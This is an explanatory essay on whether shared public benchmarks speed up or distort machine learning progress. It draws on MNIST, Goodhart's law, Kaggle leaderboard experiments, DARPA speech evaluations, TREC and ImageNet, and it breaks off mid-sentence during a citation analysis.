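# Do shared public benchmarks speed up AI progress or distort it?

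## What a shared benchmark is, and how it could change the pace of research

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed task with data, a scoring rule and a set of conditions, which researchers use to compare systems. It is shared and public if anyone who follows the rules can enter and the results go into an open record. The word comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove in a surface that surveyors used as a reference point for measuring elevations (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025).

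Researchers in pattern recognition built the first shared benchmarks in the late 1950s. The method became established in the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began to judge projects by their scores on common tasks. Outside research, companies now quote scores when they release a model, and the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

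Researchers disagree about whether all this testing has made the field move faster. "History shows that benchmarks accelerate progress," wrote Mattson, Cheng and colleagues (2019) in *MLPerf Training Benchmark*, which introduced an industry-wide test of training speed. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026), which concerns models of atoms and materials, credits benchmarks with lower barriers to entry and visible gains in accuracy. It also warns that once funding, publication and careers depend on a score, people design models to do well on it, sometimes neglecting problems that matter more in practice.

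### The parts of a benchmark

A machine learning model is a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training fits those parameters to data. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs, such as a label for a photograph or the next words of a text.

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, shows how the parts of a benchmark fit together. The task is to look at a small grayscale image and name the digit, from 0 to 9. The usual version has 60,000 images for training and another 10,000 that form the test set, the examples on which researchers score a model. The model should not see these during training, since it could then memorize the answers. The metric is the rule that turns the model's outputs into a number. In symbols, for *n* test images,

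error = (1/*n*) × Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

where *x*ᵢ is an image, *y*ᵢ its correct label, *f*(*x*ᵢ) the model's answer, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A model that misreads 70 of the 10,000 images has an error of 0.7%.

A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by score, and the best published score at a given time is called the state of the art. Yann LeCun, one of the creators of MNIST, kept an informal leaderboard on a personal website, and the textbook chapter *Datasets* reproduces it as it stood in February 1999. On that list, a simple linear classifier had an error rate of 12.0%, and a combination of neural networks had the lowest, 0.7%. Current methods get about 99.87% of the digits right. MNIST is now saturated, which means that top scores are so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates systems.

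A benchmark score supports a narrower claim than people often assume. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) list three conditions in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that together make a test score a sound estimate of performance on new data of the same kind. The test data must be independent of the model, the examples must be independent draws from a single source, and there must be enough of them. Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, breaks the first condition. Even when all three hold, a low error on MNIST only supports a claim about digits like those in MNIST. Claiming progress in reading handwriting, or in recognizing images generally, requires further evidence that the score carries over.

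### Speed, accuracy and preference

Some benchmarks measure how fast a system runs. The designers fix the work, and usually the quality the result must reach, and entrants compete on speed. For training, the usual measure is time to train, the wall-clock time a system needs to bring a model to a set quality target. For inference, it is often throughput, the work completed per second, which for language models is counted in tokens (words or pieces of words).

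Accuracy benchmarks score a model's answers by comparing them to a reference, as MNIST does, or by running a check, such as whether a coding model's program passes a set of tests. In preference benchmarks, which have no reference answer, people see the outputs of two models and choose the one they like better. A statistical method then turns many of these choices into a ranking.

A gain means something different in each case. Training time is a physical measurement of the run, and halving it means the run takes half as long. The meaning of a two-point gain in accuracy depends on which examples the designers chose and on the starting score. Going from 97% to 99% removes two thirds of the remaining errors, while going from 50% to 52% removes one in twenty-five. A preference score shows how a model compares with the other models in the pool, according to the people who happened to vote.

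### What a speed-up is made of

Speed-up is the old time divided by the new time for the same task. It can reflect larger budgets as well as technical advances, although it looks like the most reliable of these measures.

In an invented example, a training run that took 60 minutes last year takes 5 minutes this year, a speed-up of 12. This year's team used four times as many chips, and each chip was twice as fast. Four times the chips would ideally cut the time by a factor of 4, but chips have to exchange data and wait for one another. Sharma's slides on parallel benchmarking define scaling efficiency as the actual speed-up divided by the ideal one. At 90% efficiency, the extra chips make the run 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 times as fast. The faster chips bring the total to 7.2, and the remaining factor of about 1.7 (12 ÷ 7.2) comes from software.

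| Change | Factor | Run time afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's system | | 60 minutes |
| Four times the chips, at 90% efficiency | 3.6 | 16.7 minutes |
| Chips twice as fast | 2 | 8.3 minutes |
| Better software (the remainder) | about 1.7 | 5 minutes |

Anyone with the money could have bought four times the chips a year earlier, and doing so added no knowledge about how to train models. The 90% efficiency is harder to classify, because keeping many chips busy takes engineering. Under Amdahl's law, a standard formula in parallel computing, if a fraction *s* of the work cannot be split up, *N* times the chips give a speed-up of at most 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*). An efficiency of 90% at four times the chips corresponds to an *s* of about 3.7%. With the same *s*, sixteen times the chips would give a speed-up of only about 10, and no number of chips could give more than 27. A team that finds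 a way to shrink *s* has made technical progress, even if only large machines benefit.

The faster chips are technical progress too, though the credit goes to their designers and manufacturers, and buyers may pay more for them. This year's run uses four times as many chips for a twelfth of the time, so chip-time (the number of chips multiplied by minutes) falls by a factor of 3. The cost of the run also falls by a factor of 3 if the new chips rent for the same price as the old ones, but only by a factor of 1.5 if they rent for twice as much.

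The software factor is the clearest case of progress in method, but it is also the least certain number in the table, because it is calculated by dividing the total by all the other factors. If the true scaling efficiency were 75%, the software factor would be 2. Any change in the benchmark's rules between the two years would also be counted in it.

### How a benchmark could speed research up

The most basic way a shared benchmark could speed up research is by making results easy to compare. Without a common test set, each laboratory would collect its own data and report results that nobody could compare with those of other laboratories. *Datasets* cites a study in which Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model they tried did worse on the new sets, by a margin equal to about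 five years of progress in the field. If scores change that much even when researchers carefully copy a test set, comparisons between separately collected test sets are close to worthless.

A benchmark can also spread methods that work. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered a million dollars for better predictions of its customers' film ratings, and 5,169 teams entered. The contest brought recognition to matrix factorization, a neglected technique that describes each viewer and each film by a short list of numbers and combines them to predict a rating. Researchers had proposed it for film recommendation in 1998, but they lacked proof that it beat the usual approach of looking for similar viewers or films. The public leaderboard supplied that proof, and the contest is often mistakenly credited with discovering the technique.

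Benchmarks can also change the pace of research through competition. A team that can see a rival's score knows how much it must improve to win. Scores also attract attention and money, because a sponsor who cannot judge the research can still see that scores are rising. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. Such money may be new to the field, or it may be diverted from other projects. If it is diverted, the benchmark speeds up one line of work by slowing down another, and the leaderboard shows only the speedup.

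### Goodhart's law and other distortions

The standard objection to scoring research this way is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for improving it. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms by which this happens, all of which can affect benchmarks.

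The regressional kind is purely statistical and can occur without any bad behavior. A model's score can be written as *M* = *G* + noise, where *G* is the quality one cares about. Choosing the highest *M* therefore selects partly for quality and partly for luck. If quality and luck vary equally across the entries, and both follow a bell curve, the winner's true lead over the average entry is on average half its measured lead. On the 1999 MNIST list, the best entry led the next by 0.1 points, or ten images, a gap that a fresh set of digits could easily have reversed.

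Extremal Goodhart arises when competition pushes scores into a range where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. When models approach the maximum score, for example, most of their remaining errors may be on mislabeled or ambiguous test items, and a model that gets those "right" has learned the labelers' mistakes. In causal Goodhart, someone raises the score without improving the quality it is meant to measure, such as by training on the test questions. Adversarial Goodhart arises when participants' aims differ from those of the organizers, who want to know which model is best. A company may want a high score for its marketing, and it will look for the easiest way to get one.

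None of this measures how large the damage is. Scores dropped on the rebuilt image tests, but the models' ranking hardly changed, so a researcher who chose a method by its rank would still have chosen well. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* concludes that the cases for and against benchmarks are both correct, because the two sides want different things from the score. The stable ranking on image tests is less reassuring for language models. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, points out that these models train on huge collections of web text that testers neither know nor control. A worse model may rank higher because its training data happened to include more material resembling the test.

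Crowding is a separate problem that would exist even if every score were accurate. When many groups work on the same few tasks, fewer people work on other questions, and a method that suits the popular task can displace a more promising one. *Datasets* describes a case from the 1990s, when support vector machines, a rival technique, were competitive with neural networks on digit benchmarks. This was one reason interest in neural networks declined. Neural networks proved clearly superior later, on larger and harder image benchmarks.

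Selective reporting distorts the published record. In *Misleading Performance Claims in Parallel Computations*, Bailey (2009) collected examples from peer-reviewed papers of authors inflating figures for computer speed. In machine learning, the simplest way to inflate a result is to repeat a run and report only the best score. Training involves random choices, so the same method gives slightly different scores each time. If the scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of twenty runs will beat the average run by nearly 0.6 points, with no improvement in the method. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should value ideas above scores, cites studies in which such variation was large enough to obscure the reported gains.

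### The counterfactual pace

Rising scores show progress on a benchmark, but not that the benchmark caused it. The benchmark's effect is the difference between the actual pace of research and the counterfactual pace, the pace without the benchmark, which nobody observes. Suppose the error on some task halves in four years. If the field would otherwise have needed six years, the benchmark sped up progress by two years. If it would have needed three, because researchers would have dropped an unpromising approach sooner, the benchmark delayed progress by a year. The leaderboard would look the same in both cases. A world without the benchmark would also have no scores on it, so the comparison needs a measure of progress that does not depend on the benchmark.

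The Max Planck essay credits benchmarks with driving the field, but it concedes that their success is "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson".

The best evidence would come from experiments, and a few exist for one channel. For *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2020) invited 220 students to 44 small contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions. Each group of five had ten days to estimate the values of a function, and the most accurate student won a $50 gift card. Half the contests, chosen at random, displayed a live leaderboard. The contests with a leaderboard drew about 39 submissions on average, compared with about 8 in the others. Their best scores were also 0.057 higher, in a study where the average best score was 0.192.

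The same authors studied 57 large Kaggle contests with cash prizes, all of which had leaderboards. They built a model of how contestants decide whether to submit again or quit, fitted it to the contest records, and used it to calculate what would have happened with the rankings hidden. The leaderboard raised submissions by 21% on average and the top score by 1.7%, mainly because strong contestants stayed in longer. In about a fifth of the contests, it lowered the top score. Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, showed in theory that public feedback can reduce both the number of attempts and the winning result when a contest has a fixed end date, since a contestant who sees an unbeatable score has good reason to stop. Their laboratory experiment largely supported this prediction.

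So a leaderboard usually helps in contests like Kaggle's, though how much depends on the contest. This is weak evidence about benchmarks as a whole, because both groups in Lemus and Marshall's experiment had the same task, data and scoring rule, and only the display of the rankings differed. The students also couldn't choose their own problems, as researchers do over a decade.

Comparisons between fields are broader but provide weaker evidence. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) calls the shared focus on benchmarks a key driver of rapid progress in machine learning, and contrasts it with causal inference, the study of what causes what, where good benchmarks are scarce. But causal inference lacks benchmarks because real data never show the true answer. A patient either takes the drug or does not, and nobody sees the other outcome. This missing information would slow the field down with or without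 leaderboards. Comparing one field before and after it adopts a benchmark has a similar problem, since people tend to build benchmarks where progress already looks likely. Such a comparison is more convincing if progress speeds up soon after the benchmark appears, while progress on related problems, with the same computers and general methods, continues at its earlier pace.

Where statistics cannot help, detailed histories can show whether a method existed before the benchmark, who ignored it, and what changed their minds. Matrix factorization had been in print for eight years when the Netflix contest began, so it is hard to argue that everyone was about to adopt it anyway. But the contest brought a new set of 100 million ratings along with the leaderboard, and the data alone might have been enough to get the method adopted.

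## Government evaluations of speech recognition and text search

DARPA began funding research through shared tests in the 1980s because it had no good way to tell whether the work it paid for was making progress. In the early decades of AI, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, researchers promised to solve problems like translation and object recognition within months or a few years. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose research DARPA supported, asked students to build a significant part of a visual system over one summer.

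John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, did much to end this way of funding language research. He chaired the committee behind the 1966 ALPAC report, which criticized machine translation, and three years later he criticized speech recognition in a letter to a journal, "Whither Speech Recognition?". Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, calls these the "glamour-and-deceit" criticisms: researchers were winning money with exciting promises nobody could check. A funding winter followed. DARPA funded a speech program into the mid-1970s, grew frustrated with it, and then funded no such research for about ten years.

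### How scores came to decide funding

Charles Wayne, a program manager at DARPA, restarted the money in the mid-1980s by attaching an evaluation to it. Several teams worked on the same speech task with the same recordings, and on a fixed date they all ran their systems on new recordings. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, scored the results. The metric was word error rate:

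word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

A system that gets 6 words of a 100-word passage wrong, misses 3 and adds 1 has an error rate of 10%. A sponsor who knows nothing about phonetics can follow that number from year to year. The combination of public data, a common metric and scheduled tests on unseen material became known as the common task method.

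Church argues that no other sort of program could have won funding at the time, at least in America. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011), he wrote that after several funding busts, researchers were fairly receptive to an approach that promised reliable results.

The approach they accepted owed a great deal to Fred Jelinek, whose group at IBM treated speech recognition as a statistical problem. The group estimated from data how likely each word was to follow the few words before it, instead of writing grammar rules. In *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, Church and Liberman (2021) repeat a famous line from this work, that the recognizer's performance went up "every time I fire a linguist". Liberman, in the 2010 obituary *Fred Jelinek*, ranks Jelinek's part in promoting competitive evaluation above his technical work, and even above his campaign for statistical methods.

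In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, Bob Moore recalls hearing Jelinek speak in 1984. Moore then believed in formal grammars and felt sure that Jelinek's statistical approach could not be useful. He gradually changed his mind from about 1989, when the two began to meet often at DARPA's speech and language meetings and at academic events. Many others in the field changed their minds too. According to Church and Liberman, very few papers at the main computational linguistics conferences were statistical in 1990, but nearly all were a decade later.

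Church attributes the method's success mainly to money, since a score protected the sponsor from being fooled. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who draw on Liberman and the statistician David Donoho, emphasize that researchers moved from grand claims about intelligence to concrete problems with data that anyone could use. They add that DARPA had the authority and money to make the method a norm. These explanations are compatible, but much of the history comes from people with a stake in it. Liberman, for example, directs the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes many of the shared data sets. The switch to statistics also came as computers grew faster and digital text more plentiful, so some of it would probably have happened anyway.

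### One year of the Text REtrieval Conference

Text search researchers also had trouble proving that their methods worked. From the 1960s Gerard Salton, at Harvard and then Cornell, developed programs that indexed documents automatically and ranked them by likely relevance. In the late 1980s Salton urged DIALOG, a large commercial search service, to adopt some of these techniques. DIALOG was reluctant because nobody had tested them on large collections. The largest test collection in common use had about 12,000 documents.

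In 1991 Donna Harman of NIST built one with about 750,000 documents for a DARPA program, then proposed opening it to everyone and holding a workshop. Some 25 organizations took part in the first Text REtrieval Conference, or TREC, in 1992. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, describe how a year of TREC ran once the conference had settled into a routine:

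1. In November researchers proposed "tracks", separate contests for tasks such as web search or question answering. A committee chose among them in December and invited entries.
2. Around March the participants received the documents and prepared their systems.
3. In late spring the organizers released the questions. Teams usually had six to eight weeks to return their results, which left little time for changing a system.
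4. By August each team had sent in its system's output, typically a ranked list of documents for each question.
5. Human assessors, for many tracks former intelligence analysts, judged which documents were relevant. Teams got their scores in the early fall.
6. In November the teams met for about two days at NIST's campus in Maryland to discuss the results.

Participants held the documents for months but could not have seen the answers, because the assessors had not yet produced them. Judging all 750,000 documents at one minute each would have taken 12,500 hours for a single question, so TREC used pooling, which Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen had proposed in 1975. The organizers merged the first 100 documents from each system's list and had the assessors judge only those. With 25 systems, the pool would contain at most 2,500 documents, and fewer when the lists overlapped.

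With pooling, documents outside the pool normally count as irrelevant, so a later system gets no credit for finding relevant documents that all the original entrants missed. Old TREC collections therefore slightly favor methods that resemble those of the original entrants.

The two basic measures were precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that the system retrieves. If 50 documents in a collection are relevant and a system returns 40, of which 30 are relevant, its precision is 75% and its recall 60%. Returning more documents tends to raise recall and lower precision. To summarize ranked results in a single number, researchers often use mean average precision. They compute the precision at the rank of each relevant document, average those values (counting zero for any the system missed), and then average over all the questions.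 If a question has two relevant documents and the system ranks them first and third, its average precision for that question is (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83.

TREC also got teams to share their methods. Most teams attended the workshop, where many presented their results, including failures. They also wrote papers, which NIST made available to outsiders about six months later. NIST (2011) calls the research "precompetitive". Companies had more to lose from sharing than universities did, and Rowe and colleagues suggest that some companies stayed away for fear of revealing proprietary techniques.

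At least one method from these papers was used directly in a product. Around 1994 Eric Brewer, an assistant professor at Berkeley, was looking for someone who knew about search. Colleagues pointed him to William Cooper, who had published a document-ranking formula at TREC, and that formula became the basis of the search engine Inktomi.

Some evidence also points to steady improvement. In 1997 Buckley, Singhal and Mitra ran each year's systems on the 1992 test collection and found that most had improved significantly. Their own system, a descendant of Salton's called SMART, had gained 20% to 25% a year, fast enough to double its score in three to four years. Because every system was tested on the same collection, the gains can't be due to easier questions. But developers could study that collection from 1992 onward, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with it.

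### RTI's estimate of the return

NIST hired RTI International, a nonprofit research institute, to estimate the value of TREC from 1991 to 2009. Rowe and colleagues received 404 responses to a web survey. They based the estimate on the 93 respondents who said they worked for American organizations: 61 at universities, 28 at companies and 4 at government or institutional laboratories.

The survey used a bidding game because researchers found the question originally planned, what people would have spent without TREC, too hard to answer. The software set an opening figure based on the size of the respondent's research staff and the number of years the organization had used TREC. For ten researchers over ten years, it was about $7.3 million, the sum of half the assumed staff cost and a membership fee for a data consortium. The survey asked whether TREC had contributed at least that much value,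 then raised the figure after a "yes" or lowered it after a "no" until the answer changed.

The reported benefits totaled $105 million. Rowe and colleagues then assumed that organizations that had not replied got the same benefit per research dollar as those that had, which raised the total to $153 million. With costs of about $30 million and later years discounted at 7%, they estimated a return of $3.35 per dollar, or $5.07 including the organizations that had not replied. (One passage gives the program's cost as $41.7 million, but the tables and a working paper by Link, Rowe and Wood (2011) agree on about $29 million. The other $1 million is the cost of attending workshops.) NIST has since quoted the return in slides promoting challenge problems.

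The survey recruited respondents in a way that favored TREC. RTI used the mailing lists of TREC and the main research society for search, and the questionnaire excluded anyone who had never used a TREC resource. People who had left the field, or whose line of work had suffered because it scored badly at TREC, had little chance of being counted. Rowe and colleagues concede that the sample was "somewhat biased".

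The survey's wording also encouraged high valuations. The invitation said that answers would help TREC with its planning, and respondents had to imagine NIST closing the program just before they put a value on its past benefits. The valuation question opened with a list of ways their research might have gone worse without TREC. In bidding games, as the study acknowledges, answers also tend to move toward the opening figure, which in this survey was in the millions for any sizable group.

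A few large answers account for much of the $105 million estimate. Thirteen respondents at American search and software companies gave values averaging $6.5 million, and the highest was $27.6 million, about a quarter of the total. Valuations from the universities and one government laboratory came to only $14.8 million, half of what TREC cost. Interviews showed that companies were mostly adding up what it would have cost them to reach the same quality on the same schedule without TREC. That overstates the benefit if they would have settled for lower quality or a slower schedule.

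RTI's findings also depend on its assumption that nobody else would have created anything like TREC in 18 years, although its own interviews suggested that another agency might eventually have done so.

Other errors make the return too low, since it leaves out the benefits to search engine users and to researchers abroad. Even if the valuations as a whole were three times too high, TREC would still have covered its costs. It probably paid for itself, but the survey cannot support a figure as exact as $3.35.

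Comparisons within the sample are safer because the same enthusiasts answered every question. Among users of each resource, 85% said the test collections were very important to their research, 82% said this of the evaluation methods, and 55% said it of the workshops. By this measure, the test collections and evaluation methods mattered more than the annual workshops.

### How much of web search was due to TREC

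The survey's best-known finding concerns web search. Respondents imagined using a 2009 search engine on a 1999 computer to search the web of 1999, then estimated how much faster they would find what they needed and how much of that gain came from TREC. On average they said 215% faster and credited TREC with 32% of the improvement. From this Rowe and colleagues calculated that without TREC, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion hours on web searches over the decade on top of the 8.6 billion they did spend.

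The 32% is an average of guesses. In its request for approval of the survey, NIST argued that search researchers were best able to judge TREC's effect. They may well have been, but most of the 93 worked at universities, and how commercial search engines work is largely secret. Nobody traced particular improvements back to TREC. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, credited TREC with having "revitalized research on information retrieval". But he also told RTI that its influence on web search had weakened from the early 2000s, when its collections became smaller than those search companies were using, and that period covers most of the decade in question.

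The estimate of 3.15 billion hours is even weaker, because it applies the full ten-year gain to every year from 1999 on. If the gain built up evenly, as Rowe and colleagues say they assumed, the same answers give about 2.2 billion hours. They advise caution about the web search results and left them out of their calculation of the return per dollar.

### What older researchers say the field lost

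RTI asked users of a shared evaluation about its benefits. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers about how their field had changed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), and the researchers described losses as well as benefits.

The senior researchers among them remembered a small community in which everyone knew one another. DARPA gave out what one called "patient money", which required no deliverables or statement of work. People showed what their systems could do in toy demonstrations, and colleagues judged the work by whether it impressed them. Benchmarks spread in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as the field grew too large to rely on personal trust. One participant blamed Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, for ending support for wild ideas that might be a breakthrough, and described the new attitude as "show me the metrics"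 every year.

Some of them regretted the loss of that willingness to take risks. They said that an idea that needed years before it scored well could no longer get funding, and their main example was neural networks, which stayed out of favor until about 2011. Others disagreed sharply. One said that comparing results on benchmarks had brought people together to exchange ideas, and others said that the field had needed numerical results before it would give up elegant methods that did not work.

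Only about six of the 26 were late-career academics, so the memories of the early days come from very few people. They are also hard to reconcile with the history of funding. Pierce attacked the system of long-term funding that didn't demand quick results, and in speech that funding had run out by the late 1970s. If Church is right that only a program built on evaluation could get funding in the mid-1980s, the alternative then was little or no research, and scoring sped the field up. That argument is much weaker for 2001. By then the field had a record of measurable progress, and DARPA could have kept some money for slower work without returning to the funding conditions of the 1970s.

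The case of neural networks is also less clear than the critics suggest. Interest in them faded in the 1990s partly because of their rivals' scores on digit benchmarks, but also because the rival methods had more tractable mathematics and the computers of the time were slow. Church and Liberman report that colleagues have suggested the field was slow to appreciate neural networks because it had no way to check whether they were a good idea. In their view, the recent emphasis on shared benchmarks has been good for these methods, and ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, is the usual example.

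Most of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed still considered benchmarks necessary, but nearly all found them increasingly insufficient. One complained that the immediate goal of a typical paper had to be "another 2%". Researchers once spent about 20 years improving their scores at labeling words as nouns, verbs and so on, but by 2023 interviewees were seeing new benchmarks "solved" within a few years, or even months.

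## ImageNet and the rise of deep learning

People who argue that benchmarks speed up research usually point to ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs used in an annual contest from 2010 to 2017. In 2012 a deep learning system, meaning a neural network with many layers, won the contest by a wide margin, and within two years almost every team was entering one.

### The data and the scoring rule

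ImageNet began as an attempt to collect pictures for most English nouns. By August 2014 it held 14.2 million images under 21,841 headings from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Its makers gathered candidate pictures from search engines, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to vote on whether each picture matched its heading.

The contest used 1,000 of these categories, with about 1.2 million training images. An older contest, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 images in 2010. The ImageNet organizers added 50,000 images for checking models during development and, from 2011, a test set of 100,000. Teams received the test images without labels and sent in their answers, and the organizers released the scores at the end.

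Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, explain why the scoring rule allowed five guesses per image. Labeling every object in every picture would have cost too much, so each picture has one label. A photograph labeled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a program cannot know which fruit the labelers had in mind. The organizers therefore counted an answer as correct if any of its five guesses matched:

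top-5 error = (1/*N*) × Σ minⱼ *d*(*c*ᵢⱼ, *C*ᵢ)

where *C*ᵢ is the label of image *i*, *c*ᵢ₁ to *c*ᵢ₅ are the five guesses, and *d* is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. At first the organizers also computed the error on the top guess alone, and a version that penalized confusing two dog breeds less than confusing a dog with a ship. All three measures put the entries in the same order, so from 2012 they kept only the top-5 error.

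The rule still marks some reasonable answers wrong. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of a photo of a dog sitting on a street. A program could name two kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign and still miss the official label. They cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet images have several plausible labels. Plain labeling mistakes are much rarer. Russakovsky and colleagues found 5 in a sample of 1,500 test images.

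### The results

The table shows the winning error rate in seven of the eight contests. The figures up to 2014 come from the organizers, and the later ones come from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
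| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto. It learned directly from the pixels, while their rivals first converted each picture into hand-designed descriptions of its edges and textures, then trained a fairly simple classifier on them. AlexNet was a convolutional network, a type of neural network that detects the same small patterns anywhere in an image, with 60 million parameters. The team trained it on graphics processors (GPUs), which were developed for video games and carry out many simple calculations at once. During training they also switched off randomly chosen units, a technique called dropout, which keeps a network from relying too heavily on a few of them.

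The runner-up in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2%, so AlexNet made 37% fewer mistakes. Luck in the choice of test images could not explain the gap, since the 99.9% confidence intervals were 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet and 25.7% to 26.7% for the runner-up. The competition drew 21 teams in its first three years combined, then 24 in 2013, most of them using convolutional networks, and 36 in 2014, nearly all using them.

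*Introduction to Computer Vision* puts a trained human's error at about 5%, which made ResNet the first winner to beat it. Russakovsky and colleagues got a similar figure, 5.1%, from one annotator who practiced on 500 images and then labeled 1,500. A second annotator, who practiced on 100 images, had an error of 12.0% on 258. The contest included 120 breeds of dog, and 37% of the first annotator's mistakes came from confusing similar breeds or species. Another 24% came from forgetting that a category existed, so the human score depended on memory for the categories as well as on visual recognition.

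In 2014 the organizers described the data as "far from saturated", because the best systems still did badly on objects such as hooks and water bottles. By the time the classification contest ended three years later, systems had little room left to improve on it.

### Did the contest convert the field?

AlexNet was a convolutional network, a type of model that dates from the 1980s, so the contest did not produce the idea behind it. *Academic competitions* (2023) concludes that the challenge served as a catalyst and test bed for the new methods but did not itself provoke them. The stronger claim is that ImageNet helped persuade researchers to adopt deep learning. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher interviewed by Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), says that without benchmarks like ImageNet the community might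 have taken many more years to embrace deep learning, and perhaps would not have done so even by 2023. In his account, neural networks carried a stigma, and only striking results on a test that people understood began to change minds.

The yearly results fit this account. Two years of competition had reduced the error by only 2.4 points, and the best conventional entry of 2012 did slightly worse than the 2011 winner. (The organizers had replaced 90 categories with dog breeds in between, which may have made the test harder.) So competition had done little for the old methods. The contest mattered because it compared an unpopular method with its best rivals on test images whose labels no team had seen.

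In 2006 Hinton and colleagues reported an error rate of 1.25% on the MNIST digits. The result revived interest in neural networks but did not persuade the field to adopt them, because digits were an easy problem by then and skeptics could doubt that the method would work on ordinary photographs. ImageNet was hard enough that success on it could answer that doubt.

Even after 2012, researchers took up deep learning unevenly. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed the careers of more than 5,000 scientists active at top machine learning venues in the decade before AlexNet. The leading venues published more and more deep learning, but researchers who had successful records or belonged to established teams adapted more slowly. Those who stayed close to their earlier work published more papers, but after 2012 those papers tended to have less impact. Part of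 the field's shift therefore came from changes in which work was accepted at conferences and cited, and many individual researchers changed their own work only partially.

### Chips and data as rival explanations

Cheap computing power is the main rival explanation. In the 1980s and 1990s, computers could train neural networks only on very small problems. Once GPUs removed that limit, some team would probably have shown what large networks could do, even without a contest. The other explanation is labeled data, because a network with 60 million parameters needs a great many examples. Russakovsky and colleagues themselves credit the breakthrough to the amount of training data, along with efficient software and GPUs.

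Every team in 2012 had the same 1.2 million training images, so the data alone cannot explain why AlexNet was so far ahead. GPUs alone cannot explain it either, because the University of Amsterdam's team used one in 2011 to train a conventional classifier and had an error of 31.0% in the classification contest. AlexNet needed both the images and the GPUs, but other teams that had both did not match its results.

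Adding more images also did less than improving the method. With extra ImageNet pictures, AlexNet's error fell from 16.4% to 15.3%. The organizers looked more closely at a harder task, finding every object in a picture. The winning score, measured by mean average precision over 200 kinds of object, rose from 22.6% in 2013 to 43.9% in 2014, but the training data also grew. Retraining two older systems on the larger set added 3.1 and 3.7 points. Adding the images from the classification contest gave two systems another 1.3 and 3.4 points. One team's improvements to its method added nearly 6 points in a year on the same data. These figures show the value of extra images to teams that already had hundreds of thousands. They are weak evidence of how far anyone would have got without the first million.

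### Free data and a shared ranking

As in the Netflix contest, free data and a shared ranking arrived together, so it is hard to tell their effects apart. If the organizers had released the images without holding a contest, Krizhevsky could still have trained AlexNet, but the Toronto team would have had to run the competing methods itself, and skeptics could have said that it ran them badly. If they had held a contest without releasing training images, the team would have had no AlexNet to enter. This suggests that the data made the result possible and that people accepted it sooner because of the ranking.

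Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2025), in *How small is big enough?*, studied how open labeled data affected deep learning, focusing mainly on CIFAR-10. The dataset has 60,000 color images in ten categories, each image only 32 by 32 pixels. Students labeled most of it at a 2008 summer school of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. It was large enough to train a neural network and small enough for a personal computer, so researchers could test a design quickly before moving to ImageNet. Rob Fergus, who helped write the labeling software, told Souza and colleagues that the AlexNet paper might not have happened without CIFAR-10.

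The study combined seven interviews with a survey and a statistical analysis of citations. The survey went to researchers whose papers mentioned the CIFAR data, and 295 replied, just under 10% of those reached. About 90% rated free availability as very or extremely important in their choice of CIFAR-10, and about 90% said the same about being able to compare their results with other people's. Users evidently wanted both, so the survey doesn't favor either the data or the ranking as the main cause.

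The citation analysis covered 28,393 papers from 2010 to 2022 that mentioned at least one of 252 labeled data sets. Souza and colleagues fitted a model of the form

expected citations = exp(*β*₁ × CIFAR-10 only + *β*₂ × CIFAR-10 with others + *β*₃ × ImageNet + other factors)

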